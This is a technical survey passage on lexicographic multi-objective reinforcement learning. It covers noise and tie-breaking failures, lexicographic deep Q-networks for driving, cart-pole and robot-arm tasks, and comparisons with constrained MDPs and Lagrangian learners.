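The first test has a single state and two actions, and reuses the preference and outcomes from the earlier example with three returns. The first action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Each of these outcomes has a utility of 9, but their average has a utility of only 5. The second action always has a utility of 7. The first action is better under ESR, but the agent compares 5 with 7 and chooses the second.

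Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and initial exploration rate. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Very high learning rates succeeded because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that such rates would work in more complex random problems.

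The second test is the deterministic problem from the earlier discussion of past rewards. The first move leads either to a state with two equally good final actions or to one where the best final action is worth 7. If the agent alternates between the two equally good actions, its estimate for the move before them lies somewhere between their vectors. At a fraction $x$ of the way from one to the other, the utility is

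$$9 - 16x + 16x^2$$

This is above 7 only if $x$ is below about 0.15 or above about 0.85. If the estimate starts at one of the two vectors, a learning rate of 0.5 moves it halfway to the other, and the utility at that midpoint is 5. A very low rate leaves the estimate near its starting point, and a very high rate moves it close to the other vector. In the experiments, intermediate learning rates produced the most failures.

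When the agent always chose the lower-numbered of two tied actions instead of picking at random, it reached the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Because the lower-numbered first move is also the correct one, Vamplew and colleagues tried the opposite rule as well. That rule prevented 1,385 failures, so most of the benefit came from breaking ties consistently rather than from favouring the correct move.

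Some settings still failed in every trial. Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent was changing its preferred action even when the Q-values of two actions were not exactly tied. The initial Q-values were deliberately set too high to encourage exploration, so each time the agent tried one of the two actions, that action's estimate fell and the other action looked better. A tie-breaking rule cannot stop this switching, because the estimates are unequal when it happens.

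One test of this explanation reduced the first reward of one of the two actions by 0.0001, making that action slightly worse. The agent then found the best policy in almost all trials. The change removes the exact tie, but it also causes one action's estimated value to eventually stay above the other's. With a learning rate of 0.5, about 17 updates of the worse action are enough for this. These runs used random tie-breaking, so they do not separate the effect of switching from that of ties.

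The preference in these tests has no thresholds. In a thresholded order, exact ties do not cause this problem if the state records past rewards. But Ding and colleagues point out that noisy estimates can create the same conditions by repeatedly changing the chosen action. For the robot, the time estimate for the drive to the junction can settle near −17, although the trip takes 10 minutes through the hall or 24 by the ring road. An alternative that takes 15 minutes would then look better than the drive, even though the route through the hall is faster.

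### Remedies

**Decaying the learning rate** is the remedy with the strongest experimental support. In Space Traders, it raised the number of successful runs with policy options from 14 to 20. A lower rate averages each estimate over more episodes. At a rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of DI's estimate falls from 0.021 to about 0.007, well inside the margin of 0.02. But lower rates also slow learning and do not remove the biases from clipping, and an agent whose rate has reached zero cannot adapt to a change in its environment. The Space Traders agents stored their values in tables. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a greater problem in neural networks, whose approximation errors add to the randomness of the environment.

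The tolerance used by Skalse and colleagues prevents small errors from breaking true ties, but adding a tolerance to a fixed threshold only lowers the threshold. If the robot accepts estimates down to 0.93 instead of 0.95, it will rarely reject the hall, whose true value is 0.955. But a route with a true value of 0.935 will now move in and out of the acceptable set, although it never meets the owner's requirement. A tolerance therefore helps only if few actions have true values near the lowered threshold. Tying the tolerance to the amount of data, as Xue and colleagues do under strict priority, at least lets it shrink as the estimates improve.

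Double Q-learning reduces systematic overestimation, but it does not remove the random variation that moves estimates across a threshold. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Vamplew and colleagues tested double Q-learning in these experiments.

Breaking ties consistently adds no overhead and clearly helped in the deterministic test. It can't help when noise makes tied actions look different or when the environment is random.

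Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing the distribution of return vectors for each action rather than only the average. In their first test, the agent could then calculate the expected utility as 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9 and choose correctly. Cai and colleagues (2023) instead use the preference to turn the accumulated return vector into a single reward at each step. Vamplew and colleagues say this eliminates interference and may reduce sensitivity to overestimation, but the agent no longer has separate Q-values that could help explain its choices. The method also optimises ESR, so it would not suit the owner in Space Traders.

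## Lexicographic deep Q-networks

A Q-table needs an entry for every action in every state. A car in traffic has far too many possible states for that, since each combination of positions and speeds is a separate state. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and outputs a Q-value for each action. The network can estimate values for states the agent has never visited by generalising from similar ones.

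Generalisation also makes training unstable, because each update changes the estimates for every state at once. *Autonomous Driving* (Li, 2019) explains the two usual remedies. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the agent trains on random batches from it. Random batches suit the training method better because it assumes independent samples, and consecutive moments of a drive closely resemble each other. A target network is an older copy of the network, refreshed from time to time, that supplies the estimate for the next state. Without it, every adjustment to the network would also shift the target it is trained to match.

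With ranked objectives, the agent can keep one network per objective and filter actions by their outputs, just as it would with tables. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of network $i$ and $\theta_i^-$ for those of its older copy, the training target is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a';\theta_i^-)$$

Training adjusts $\theta_i$ to bring $Q_i(s,a;\theta_i)$ closer to $y_i$. As before, $A_{i-1}(s')$ contains the next actions that the more important objectives allow. Designers have handled this restriction in different ways, and their choices visibly affected what their agents learned.

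The systems below date from 2018 to 2023. Some later methods for ranked objectives, such as *LPPG-RL* (2025), adjust the policy directly instead of filtering actions by value.

### A driving agent

Li and Czarnecki trained a simulated car to cross an intersection between a major and a minor road. The car has nine actions: three strengths of braking, three of acceleration, holding its speed, and changing lane to the left or right. Four modules filter these actions in order of importance:

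1. A hand-written rule removes changes into a lane that does not exist and all lane changes inside the intersection.
2. A safety network learns from a reward of −1 for a collision, or whenever the time to a collision is below 3 seconds and falling.
3. A traffic-rule network learns from a reward of −1 for failing to yield, −0.02 for failing to proceed with the right of way, and up to −1 for being in the wrong lane for a turn.
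4. A second hand-written rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit, but avoids extreme actions and lane changes.

Suppose the car approaches the major road in a single lane while another vehicle is about to cross. The first rule removes both lane changes. The safety network might then remove the two strongest accelerations, and the traffic-rule network might remove everything except braking. The last rule would choose the gentlest braking that remains.

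A car that drives at random rarely reaches the intersection, so it has little chance to learn when to yield. Having the car explore only safe actions while it learns the traffic rules, as described earlier, reduces this problem.

The networks store unclipped values, which avoids the biases from clipping. The car filters its actions by slack. During training, an action passed if its Q-value was within 0.2 of the highest among the remaining actions. Before testing, Li and Czarnecki adjusted the safety slack by hand on the training scenarios.

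A safety slack of 0.2 is generous. If a perfectly safe action is available, the filter also accepts one with a 20% chance of an immediate crash. Losses can accumulate, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the guarantee allows a total loss of 0.2/0.1 = 2, twice the penalty for a crash.

Li illustrates the problem with an agent that can wait at a cost of 1, finish at no cost, or finish at a cost of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a slack of 2, the filter rejects the finish that costs 10 but accepts waiting, because waiting once costs only 1. The agent can therefore wait forever, which also has a total discounted cost of 10.

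Li's solution adds the remaining slack to the state. The first wait leaves 1 of the original 2. Because later losses count for less, this remainder covers a loss of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 at the next step. A second wait leaves 0.11, which is too little for a third, so the agent has to finish without further loss. Its total loss is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Li proves that this method finds exactly the policies within the slack, but it requires known transition probabilities. He also proposes an approximate version that does not require them, but the driving agent used neither version.

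### Splitting safety by vehicle

The safety network receives data on up to 32 surrounding vehicles. For each one, the state includes its relative position, speed and heading, its signals, and a relation to the car such as "merging", "crossing" or "ahead". The order of the vehicles should not matter, so the network processes each one with the same layers and adds up the results before estimating Q-values.

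Li and Czarnecki also tried to make learning faster by splitting the safety task into smaller ones. Each smaller task is to avoid a collision with one particular vehicle, and has its own reward and Q-values. A single scene can then provide up to 32 lessons. Their general proposal is to feed these "factored" Q-values into the full safety network as extra inputs. The version they tested was simpler and took the lowest value for each action:

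$$Q(s,a) = \min_j Q\big((s_e, s_j), a\big)$$

Here $s_e$ describes the car itself and $s_j$ describes vehicle $j$. An action is therefore only as safe as its most dangerous pairing.

This can be too optimistic, because each pairwise value assumes that the car will next do whatever best avoids that one vehicle. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes while another follows too closely. The car can avoid the first by braking and the second by speeding up, so both values may be high even if no manoeuvre avoids both vehicles.

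### Results on the road

Li and Czarnecki compared three agents. The baseline was an ordinary DQN trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. The second agent used ranked objectives, and the third added the factored safety values. All surrounding traffic followed a rule-based model of human driving. The baseline and the second agent trained for 30 hours, and the third for 18 hours because it had already converged. The table gives the percentage of violations over 1,000 random test episodes.

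| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Ranked objectives, factored safety | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Same agent on a ring road | 3.5 | 0.4 | – |

The violations are not independent. Running out of time counts as a failure to yield, and a car that crashes early cannot go on to turn from the wrong lane. The weighted-sum agent appeared to improve at one stage of training, but videos showed that it was stopping abruptly in the middle of the road and waiting until all the traffic had gone.

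Ranking the objectives reduced collisions by about two-thirds, and the factored values reduced the remaining collisions by another two-thirds. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the baseline without significant improvement, though they acknowledge that good weights might exist. They do not report how much the hand-written rules and the manual adjustment of the slack contributed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of ranking.

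The factored agent reached a good policy in 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the other ranked agent. But the extra targets made the same amount of training take 26 minutes instead of 14, so the factored agent reached a good policy only about three times faster.

The last row of the table shows how the factored agent performed on a ring road, where entering traffic had to yield to traffic already on the ring. The agent had never encountered a ring road in training, but it performed about as well as before. Li and Czarnecki had designed the state to transfer to new roads by describing how vehicles' paths relate to each other instead of the exact shape of the road. The agent still collided in about one episode in 28, which is far too often for a real car.

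### Separate networks for ranked constraints

The driving agent's networks depend on the slack, because the slack determines which next actions the training targets may use. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020) removed this dependence by training every network separately, so a designer can change the limits without retraining.

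Their method handles chance constraints, which limit the probability of an unwanted event. The agent ranks the constraints, filters actions by their limits as TLQ does, and minimises a further objective, such as energy use, among the remaining actions. If no remaining action satisfies a constraint, the agent minimises violations of that constraint instead.

They convert a limit to the units of the discounted Q-values by dividing it by $1-\gamma$, as Gábor and colleagues did. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a 5% limit becomes 0.05/0.005 = 10.

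Giuseppi and Pietrabissa tested the method on the cart-pole problem, in which an agent balances a pole by pushing the cart beneath it. The first constraint was to keep the pole within 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) of upright, and the second was to keep the cart within 0.1 metres of the centre. The final objective was to use little force. They trained one network for each of the three aims, then ran 100 test episodes of up to 200 steps.

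| Agent | Time outside angle range | Time outside position range | Average force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle network alone | 0.7% | 48.1% | 0.39 |
| Position network alone | 15.6% | 0.2% | 2.97 |
| Ranked constraints, 5% limits | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.39 |
| Weighted sum, tuned for 5% limits | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.54 |

The ranked agent met both limits with about half the force of the weighted-sum agent, whose weights came from an extensive search. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa note that finer tuning could improve the weighted sum. When they relaxed both limits to 15%, the same three networks kept violations of the two constraints to 12.2% and 8.5%, and the average force fell to 1.17 newtons. The weighted-sum agent would have needed new weights and retraining.

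The 5% agent was much more cautious than it had to be. It chose its action with the position network in 85% of steps, which means no action seemed to satisfy both limits in those steps. But the position network alone kept the cart in range 99.8% of the time, so accurate estimates should usually have shown that the second limit could be met. The networks probably overestimated future violations.

Separate training also brings back the error that Gábor and colleagues warned against in 1998, because each network's values are computed as if the agent will pursue only that network's objective from the next step onwards. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa claim that the agent's policy is lexicographically optimal if the networks represent the values exactly. But the claim holds only if those are the values of the policy that the combined agent follows, and separate training produces the values of other policies.

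They also call the method conservative because it imposes each limit from every state instead of only on average from the start. But the toll example shows that this does not always keep an agent within its limits.

### One network for many thresholds

*gTLO* (2022) instead handles changing thresholds by making them an input to the network. The agent can then learn the right way to continue for each threshold while using what it learns about the environment for all of them.

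The network first processes the state in layers that all the objectives share. It then splits into one branch per objective, and each branch also receives the thresholds of the more important objectives. With two objectives, only the branch for the less important one receives a threshold.

During training, the agent draws a new threshold for each episode. The update uses the same restricted maximum as TLQ, or the action the filter would choose if no next action meets the earlier thresholds. *gTLO* reports that ignoring the restriction severely harmed learning when one network had to serve many thresholds. SARSA would avoid the unrestricted maximum, but it cannot learn from a replay buffer of actions chosen under other thresholds.

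The first test was Deep Sea Treasure with ten treasures, in a version where the agent receives an image of the screen instead of the submarine's coordinates. Each method had ten runs of 250,000 steps. The tests varied the threshold or weight and recorded which policies the agent produced. The hypervolume in the last column is the area that the resulting policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. Its maximum here is 1,155.

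| Method | Share of the ten best trade-offs found | Share of returned policies that are undominated | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all thresholds | 98% | 99% | 1,154.6 |
| Similar networks, one per threshold | 98% | 98% | 1,150 |
| Earlier deep TLQ, one run per threshold | 66% | 96% | 907.7 |
| One network for all weights | 20% | 100% | 762 |

The weighted-sum network found only the two extreme treasures, because the front is concave. The earlier deep version of TLQ, by Nguyen and colleagues, rarely found the two most valuable treasures.

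The separate networks eventually did almost as well as the shared one, but they needed about 142,000 steps to find all ten trade-offs, compared with 61,000 for the shared network. They were slower despite having the advantage of ten thresholds based on the known treasure values, while the shared network trained on 100 evenly spaced thresholds. However, the separate networks used the unrestricted update, so sharing may not explain all of the difference in speed.

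The second test simulated deep drawing, in which a punch presses a sheet of metal into a hollow mould. Five times during each pressing, the agent chose how firmly to hold the edge of the sheet. It had to produce walls of even thickness while using little material. Friction varied randomly between pressings, and the agent could not observe it before its first choice.

Separate networks learned faster at first, but the shared network overtook them after about 1,250 pressings. Both designs produced policies across the whole range of trade-offs. After 10,000 pressings, the weighted-sum network still produced policies only near the two ends of that range.

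These scores measure how well the policies cover the range of trade-offs, not whether each policy meets the threshold that produced it, which is what a manufacturer with a particular thickness requirement needs. *gTLO* observes that the shared network's policies followed the order of the thresholds much more closely than the separate networks' policies did. But with random friction, filtering step by step can still miss the policy that is best on average, as it does in Space Traders.

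Like TLQ, the method needs thresholded rewards to come only at the end of an episode. Both tests met this condition, and each had only two objectives.

### Continuous actions

All these agents check every action in turn. A robot arm with several joints can move in infinitely many ways, so it needs another way to represent the acceptable set. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use a test that the robot can apply to any proposed action. Let $\eta_i$ be the slack allowed on objective $i$ in each state. The test is

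$$c_i(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They call the actions that pass the test the "action indifference space" of the objective. With $K$ objectives, the combined value of an action is

$$Q_{\succ}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_K(s,a)$$

Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln 0$ counts as minus infinity, an acceptable action keeps its value on the last objective and any other action gets minus infinity. The robot then chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_{\succ}(s,a)}$, so it never chooses an unacceptable one. If only two actions were acceptable, with last-objective values of 2 and 1, it would choose them about 73% and 27% of the time.

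This rule comes from soft Q-learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing its task. Ordinary training tends to settle on a single best action. Rietz and colleagues want the robot to find many nearly optimal actions for each important objective, so that it has more actions to choose from when pursuing the less important ones.

In practice, the robot samples candidate actions from the policies it has already learned for the more important objectives, since most of these are likely to be acceptable. It discards those that fail any test and weights the rest by their value on the current objective. This avoids searching the whole action space, most of which may be forbidden.

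With three or more objectives, the tests can conflict because the formula for $c_i$ measures each loss from the best of all actions. If the second objective's best actions are all unacceptable on the first, there may be no action that passes both tests. LVI avoids this by measuring each loss from the best remaining action, so at least one action always passes.

Rietz and colleagues present $Q_{\succ}$ as proof that a single reward can express a lexicographic task. This does not contradict the earlier result that no single score can reproduce the order over all possible values. Their reward includes the tests, so the agent can calculate the reward only after learning the more important objectives. The reward also expresses the losses permitted in each state rather than a ranking of whole returns.

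### Reusing what the robot has learned

Because the combined value is a sum of parts, a designer can train each objective separately and combine the results later. Rietz and colleagues first tried this on a flat surface with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The first objective was to avoid the obstacle, and the second was to reach a goal at the top.

Without further training, the combined agent never hit the obstacle. But when it started in the middle, it sometimes drove up into the U and got stuck. The values for the second objective were high inside the U because they came from an agent that could drive straight through the obstacle. Separate training causes the same mistake in the constrained cart-pole agent.

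Rietz and colleagues corrected it by relearning the second objective with only the acceptable actions. They could reuse the data from its original training, so the agent did not have to drive again. The values inside the U fell, and the agent learned to leave the U and go around it. Its average return matched that of a path-planning algorithm. They prove that this restricted learning converges when values are stored in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

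They also compared the method with five alternatives, including two standard algorithms modified to discourage the agent from departing from its obstacle-avoiding policy. All the methods began with a nearly optimal policy for avoiding the obstacle. While learning to reach the goal, only the agent with the strict tests avoided every collision. It scored lower than some alternatives on the second objective because they took shortcuts through the obstacle. An otherwise similar agent that was penalised for failing the tests also collided, which suggests that ruling actions out works better here than penalising them.

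This protection applies only while the agent learns the less important objectives. It learns the first objective without restrictions, so it can still collide at that stage.

The last experiment used a simulated robot arm with a nine-dimensional action space. The arm's first priority was to avoid a cube-shaped region, and its second was to reach a target. It stayed out of the region even before the second objective was retrained for the combined task, and retraining improved its performance considerably. A baseline that added the two sets of Q-values moved through the region. Its designers had not intended it for strict priorities, so the comparison mainly shows that adding Q-values does not enforce them.

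The designer still has to choose each $\eta_i$ by hand, in the units of the learned Q-values, which can be hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues suggest examining the values in a few important states and setting the slack to exclude unwanted actions. In high-dimensional problems, the designer can sample actions to estimate the range of values. This makes the choice easier in the examined states, but the same slack applies in all other states.

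## Comparison with constrained Markov decision processes

A designer who knows an acceptable level for every objective but one does not have to rank them. The problem can be modelled as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises the remaining objective while keeping the others within fixed limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the rest restrict the policy, and gives the example of a government choosing measures against the spread of a virus.

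Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state, and let $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ be its expected total cost of type $i$. With limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m$$

For the delivery robot, a 0.95 probability of intact delivery becomes a limit of 0.05 on expected damage. To write the same task in thresholded lexicographic form, the designer turns each cost into a negative objective with a threshold of $-d_i$, ranks these objectives, and puts the reward last. The agent then maximises, in order,

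$$\min(-J_{c_1}(\pi), -d_1),\;\dots,\;\min(-J_{c_m}(\pi), -d_m),\; J_r(\pi)$$

Under SER, the two problems have the same solutions if some policy meets every limit, because all the clipped values then reach their maximum and the policies that achieve this are ranked by reward alone. The problems differ only when no policy does. In practice, the algorithms also differ in which policies they can find.

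### Frequencies and prices

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can solve a CMDP as a linear program. It chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state. If $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the return and the costs are weighted sums of these numbers:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le d_i$$

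The frequencies also have to be consistent. The agent must leave each non-terminal state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the episode as one entry into $s_0$:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\, x(s',a')$$

The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. Miura and colleagues use this form for episodes that are sure to end. Discounting multiplies the last sum by $\gamma$.

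Space Traders makes a small example. Let $x_I$, $x_D$ and $x_T$ be the frequencies of the indirect, direct and teleporter routes out, and $y_I$, $y_D$ and $y_T$ those of the routes back. The planner minimises the mean time

$$12x_I + 5.5x_D + 10y_I + 7.9y_D$$

subject to

$$x_I + x_D + x_T = 1$$
$$y_I + y_D + y_T = x_I + 0.9x_D + 0.85x_T$$
$$y_I + 0.9y_D + 0.85y_T \ge 0.88$$

The solution is $x_T = 0.8$, $x_I = 0.2$ and $y_I = 0.88$, with a mean time of 11.2. The ship uses the teleporter on 80% of outward trips and always returns by the indirect route. This is the random mixture described earlier. The second constraint includes the share of ships that reach the far planet, which is information TLQ lacks.

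The solution randomises only at home. In general, a problem with $m$ limits has an optimal policy that needs at most $m$ more actions than the states it visits, so with one limit it mixes two actions in at most one state. The policy also needs no memory. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025) cites Altman for the result that random policies based on the current state suffice when the objective and the constraints are discounted returns. It also notes that this fails for ω-regular requirements, which are conditions on an entire infinite run, such as returning to a charger again and again.

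A learner without a model usually works with the Lagrangian form, which puts a price $\lambda_i \ge 0$ on each cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \left(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i\right)$$

For fixed multipliers $\lambda_i$, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with the single reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. The learner improves its policy for the current multipliers and adjusts them more slowly. It raises $\lambda_i$ while the corresponding cost is above its limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. The limits therefore determine the weights during training, whereas a designer who uses fixed weights has to guess them in advance.

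### Two one-step problems

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action has a cost of 0 and a reward of 0, the risky action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.4.

If the agent takes the risk with probability $p$, its expected cost and reward are both $p$. With a cost limit of 0.4, the constrained optimum is therefore to take the risk 40% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.4. A filter with a threshold of −0.4 tests each action separately. The safe action passes with a value of 0 and the risky one fails with −1, so the agent always takes the safe action and earns no reward.

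The filter causes this difference, not the ranking. If random policies are allowed and the threshold applies to the average, the 40% mixture has the highest reward of any policy that meets the threshold, so it is also the thresholded lexicographic optimum. If the owner forbids random choices, the safe action also solves the constrained problem. The objective itself rules out the risk only under ESR, because the average clipped value is then $-0.4 - 0.6p$, which falls as $p$ rises above zero.

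Learning with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ also has a difficulty in this example. The risky action scores $1 - \lambda$ and the safe one scores 0, so an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action takes the risk when $\lambda$ is below 1 and plays safe when it is above 1. Suppose each update changes $\lambda$ by 0.1 times the difference between the cost and the limit. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.06 after a risky choice and falls by 0.04 after a safe one, so the changes balance only if the agent takes the risk in 40% of updates. The average over training is correct, but the final policy is either always risky or always safe. A policy-gradient learner can at least represent the mixture, because it adjusts action probabilities.

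The second problem has the same risky action and limit of 0.4, and a careful action with a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0. Every policy has a cost of at least 0.5, so none satisfies the constraint and the constrained problem has no solution. The thresholded lexicographic problem does have a solution. Both actions miss the threshold of −0.4, so the agent takes the careful action, whose value of −0.5 is higher than the risky action's −1.

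A Lagrangian learner would not report the failure. The careful action scores $-0.5\lambda$ and the risky one $1 - \lambda$, so the agent becomes careful once $\lambda$ passes 2. The cost is still 0.1 above the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising by 0.01 per update and never converges. Even so, the agent ends up behaving as in the lexicographic solution.

The better response depends on how strict the limit is. If 0.4 was the owner's rough guess, a robot that can only get down to 0.5 is more useful than an error message. If 0.4 is a legal maximum, the robot should not run, and a designer who uses a lexicographic method has to check the final cost separately.

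### What else the formulations assume

The limits in a CMDP have equal status. Suppose the owner wants 95% of parcels intact and an average trip of at most 10 minutes, and would then like to save battery power. If the only routes are the ring road, the back corridor and the main hall, the fastest mix of routes that delivers 95% intact averages about 13.8 minutes, so the two limits conflict. The CMDP doesn't specify which limit to relax. An agent that ranks safety first keeps to 95% and accepts the longer average trip. Increasing the Lagrange multipliers would not reproduce this ranking, because each multiplier grows in proportion to how far its own limit is violated, measured in that limit's units.

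The constraints in a CMDP also apply only from the starting state. This helps in the first maze from the discussion of thresholds, where no practical state-by-state slack both allows the detour and rules out wasted moves. A limit of four moves for the whole trip does both. Miura and colleagues prove more generally that, when slack is measured from the start, an optimal policy that is certain to reach the goal exists if some policy is certain to reach it and every policy that might never reach it has infinite expected cost on the primary objective. The lower-ranked costs don't have to meet this condition, so they can be zero in most states, as with a penalty for hitting obstacles.

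But the owner may not mean a limit on the average. In the toll example, the budget is $10 per trip. A driver who always takes the coast road could go to the lake on 20% of trips, paying $14 each time, and to the old town on the rest, paying $9. The average is $10, so this policy satisfies the constraint, and its average pleasure is 10, compared with 9 for the best trip within the budget. An employer who reimburses each trip separately would still reject one claim in five. The designer would have to add the remaining budget to the state, as before, or limit the probability of overspending.

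As with slack measured from the starting state, the right action can depend on where the agent began. Suppose a robot at a junction must choose between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4. If it starts at the junction, it can choose the costlier action 40% of the time. If it starts at a depot and incurs an unavoidable cost of 0.4 on the way, it must choose the zero-cost action at the same junction. With strict priority for cost, it chooses the zero-cost action in both cases, which Shakerinava and colleagues see as the advantage of strict priority.

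A further advantage of strict priority, which Skalse and colleagues emphasise, is that the designer does not need to know what level of safety is attainable. A limit that is too high lets the agent accept harm it could have avoided. In the first one-step problem, setting the limit at 0.4 gives a 40% chance of harm although zero was possible. Ranked thresholds fall between strict priority and constraints, since they also need numbers but still give an answer when the numbers are too strict.

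Restricting either formulation to deterministic policies makes it much harder to solve. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), the best randomized policy under limits on expected cost can be computed in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, both for constrained problems and for lexicographic ones with slack, so no polynomial-time exact method is likely to exist. The paper notes that its problem includes versions of the knapsack problem. The same difficulty makes state-by-state thresholds fail when there are many branches.

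Approximate methods are improving. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for deterministic policies under several expected-cost limits, and that chance constraints lacked even an approximate one more than a decade after their introduction. The paper aims to resolve many such cases together.

### Turning ranked objectives into constrained problems

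A designer can state a task with ranked objectives and still use a constrained solver. For slack, the reduction comes from Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. With costs to minimise, it works as follows:

1. Solve the first objective without limits and record its best value from the start, $V_1^*(s_0)$.
2. Set the limit on that objective to $V_1^*(s_0) + \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the slack.
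3. Minimise the second objective within this limit, record the result, and add $\delta_2$ to get its limit.
4. Continue down the ranking, keeping all earlier limits in place.

The policy for the last objective is the solution, and it is optimal if the planner solves every problem in the sequence exactly. Every limit can be met, because the previous policy already meets it. Losses do not accumulate as they do in LVI, because each limit covers the whole episode.

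However, more slack does not help every objective. If the robot may damage more parcels, its shortest possible time falls. The limit on time falls too, which can leave less room to save battery power, a lower-ranked objective. Miura and colleagues cite this effect in explaining why the value of a lower-ranked objective can fluctuate as slack increases.

The cost of the method is computing time. Pineda and colleagues solved each constrained problem with a linear program over all the states, and they introduced a multi-objective version of a simulated car race that later work reused. The car had to finish quickly, then change its velocity as little as possible, then avoid unsafe areas. Miura and colleagues timed the 2015 method on three such tracks against I-dual, a search algorithm by Trevizan and colleagues. I-dual starts with a small program around the starting state and adds states only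 where the current best policy leads. Miura and colleagues also tested versions that reuse cost estimates from the first objective to guide the search for the others. With a slack of 1 on each of the first two objectives, the planning times in seconds were:

| Track | States | Full linear program | I-dual | I-dual with reused estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74,636 | 813 | 30 | 26 |
| Symmetric | 61,862 | 142 | 193 | 48 |
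| Track 1 | 14,270 | 85 | 187 | 81 |

With reused estimates, the search was about 30 times faster on the first track, where it generated under 5% of the states. On the last track, it generated more than half of the states and was barely faster. In the larger search-and-rescue problems, the full linear program solved none of the instances within an hour and 2 GB of memory, while the search methods solved between 17 and 28 of every 30. All of these methods require a known model.

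Tercan and Prabhu outline a different reduction, for ranked thresholds. If all the thresholds can be met together, their order does not matter and solving one CMDP gives the answer. If not, the main task is to find the largest $k$ for which the $k$ most important thresholds can be met together, using the linear or binary search described earlier and solving one CMDP at each step. Binary search works because adding a constraint can never make an impossible set possible.

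Finding $k$ does not finish the job, though. In the earlier conflict between 95% intact delivery and a 10-minute trip, $k$ is 1. Below its threshold, time still has priority over battery power, so the agent must next minimise time subject to the safety limit, and only then may it use any remaining freedom to save battery. The slack reduction handles this if the designer changes one line. With objectives to maximise, let $V_i^*$ be the best value that the earlier limits allow. The next limit is then

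$$J_i(\pi) \ge \min(\tau_i, V_i^*)$$

This requires the threshold if it is attainable and the best attainable value otherwise. The sequence has one problem per objective and always ends with a policy that is optimal in the thresholded order. Binary search can still save time if the agent can meet most of the thresholds.

A learner that estimates $V_i^*$ from experience will sometimes set the limit slightly too high, which makes the next problem impossible. Skalse and colleagues avoid this in the policy-gradient version of their method, which is also a sequence of constrained problems. When the agent optimises objective $i$, each earlier objective has to stay within a small tolerance of the best value found for it. The tolerance guarantees that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, a standard condition for the Lagrangian form to give the right answer. The agent learns all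 the objectives at once but uses smaller steps for the less important ones, so that the more important ones settle first.

### Benchmarks against constrained learners

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their lexicographic agents with three constrained ones. The lexicographic agents were LDQN, which stores the Q-values for each objective in a neural network and filters actions with a tolerance, and two policy-gradient agents, LA2C and LPPO. All three had to minimise cost first and then maximise reward. Their rivals each used a different kind of constraint:

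- RCPO, by Tessler and colleagues (2019), maximises reward while the expected cost stays below a limit.
- AproPO, by Miryoosefi and colleagues (2019), looks for a policy whose expected returns lie inside a given convex set. In these tests, the set placed bounds on both reward and cost.
- The actor-critic algorithm of Chow and colleagues (2017) limits the value at risk, which here means the probability that the cost exceeds a fixed amount.

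Each algorithm had ten runs in each of three environments.

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the agents except the value-at-risk one learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly as much as agents that ignored cost. RCPO and AproPO came next. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost more aggressively and earned less.

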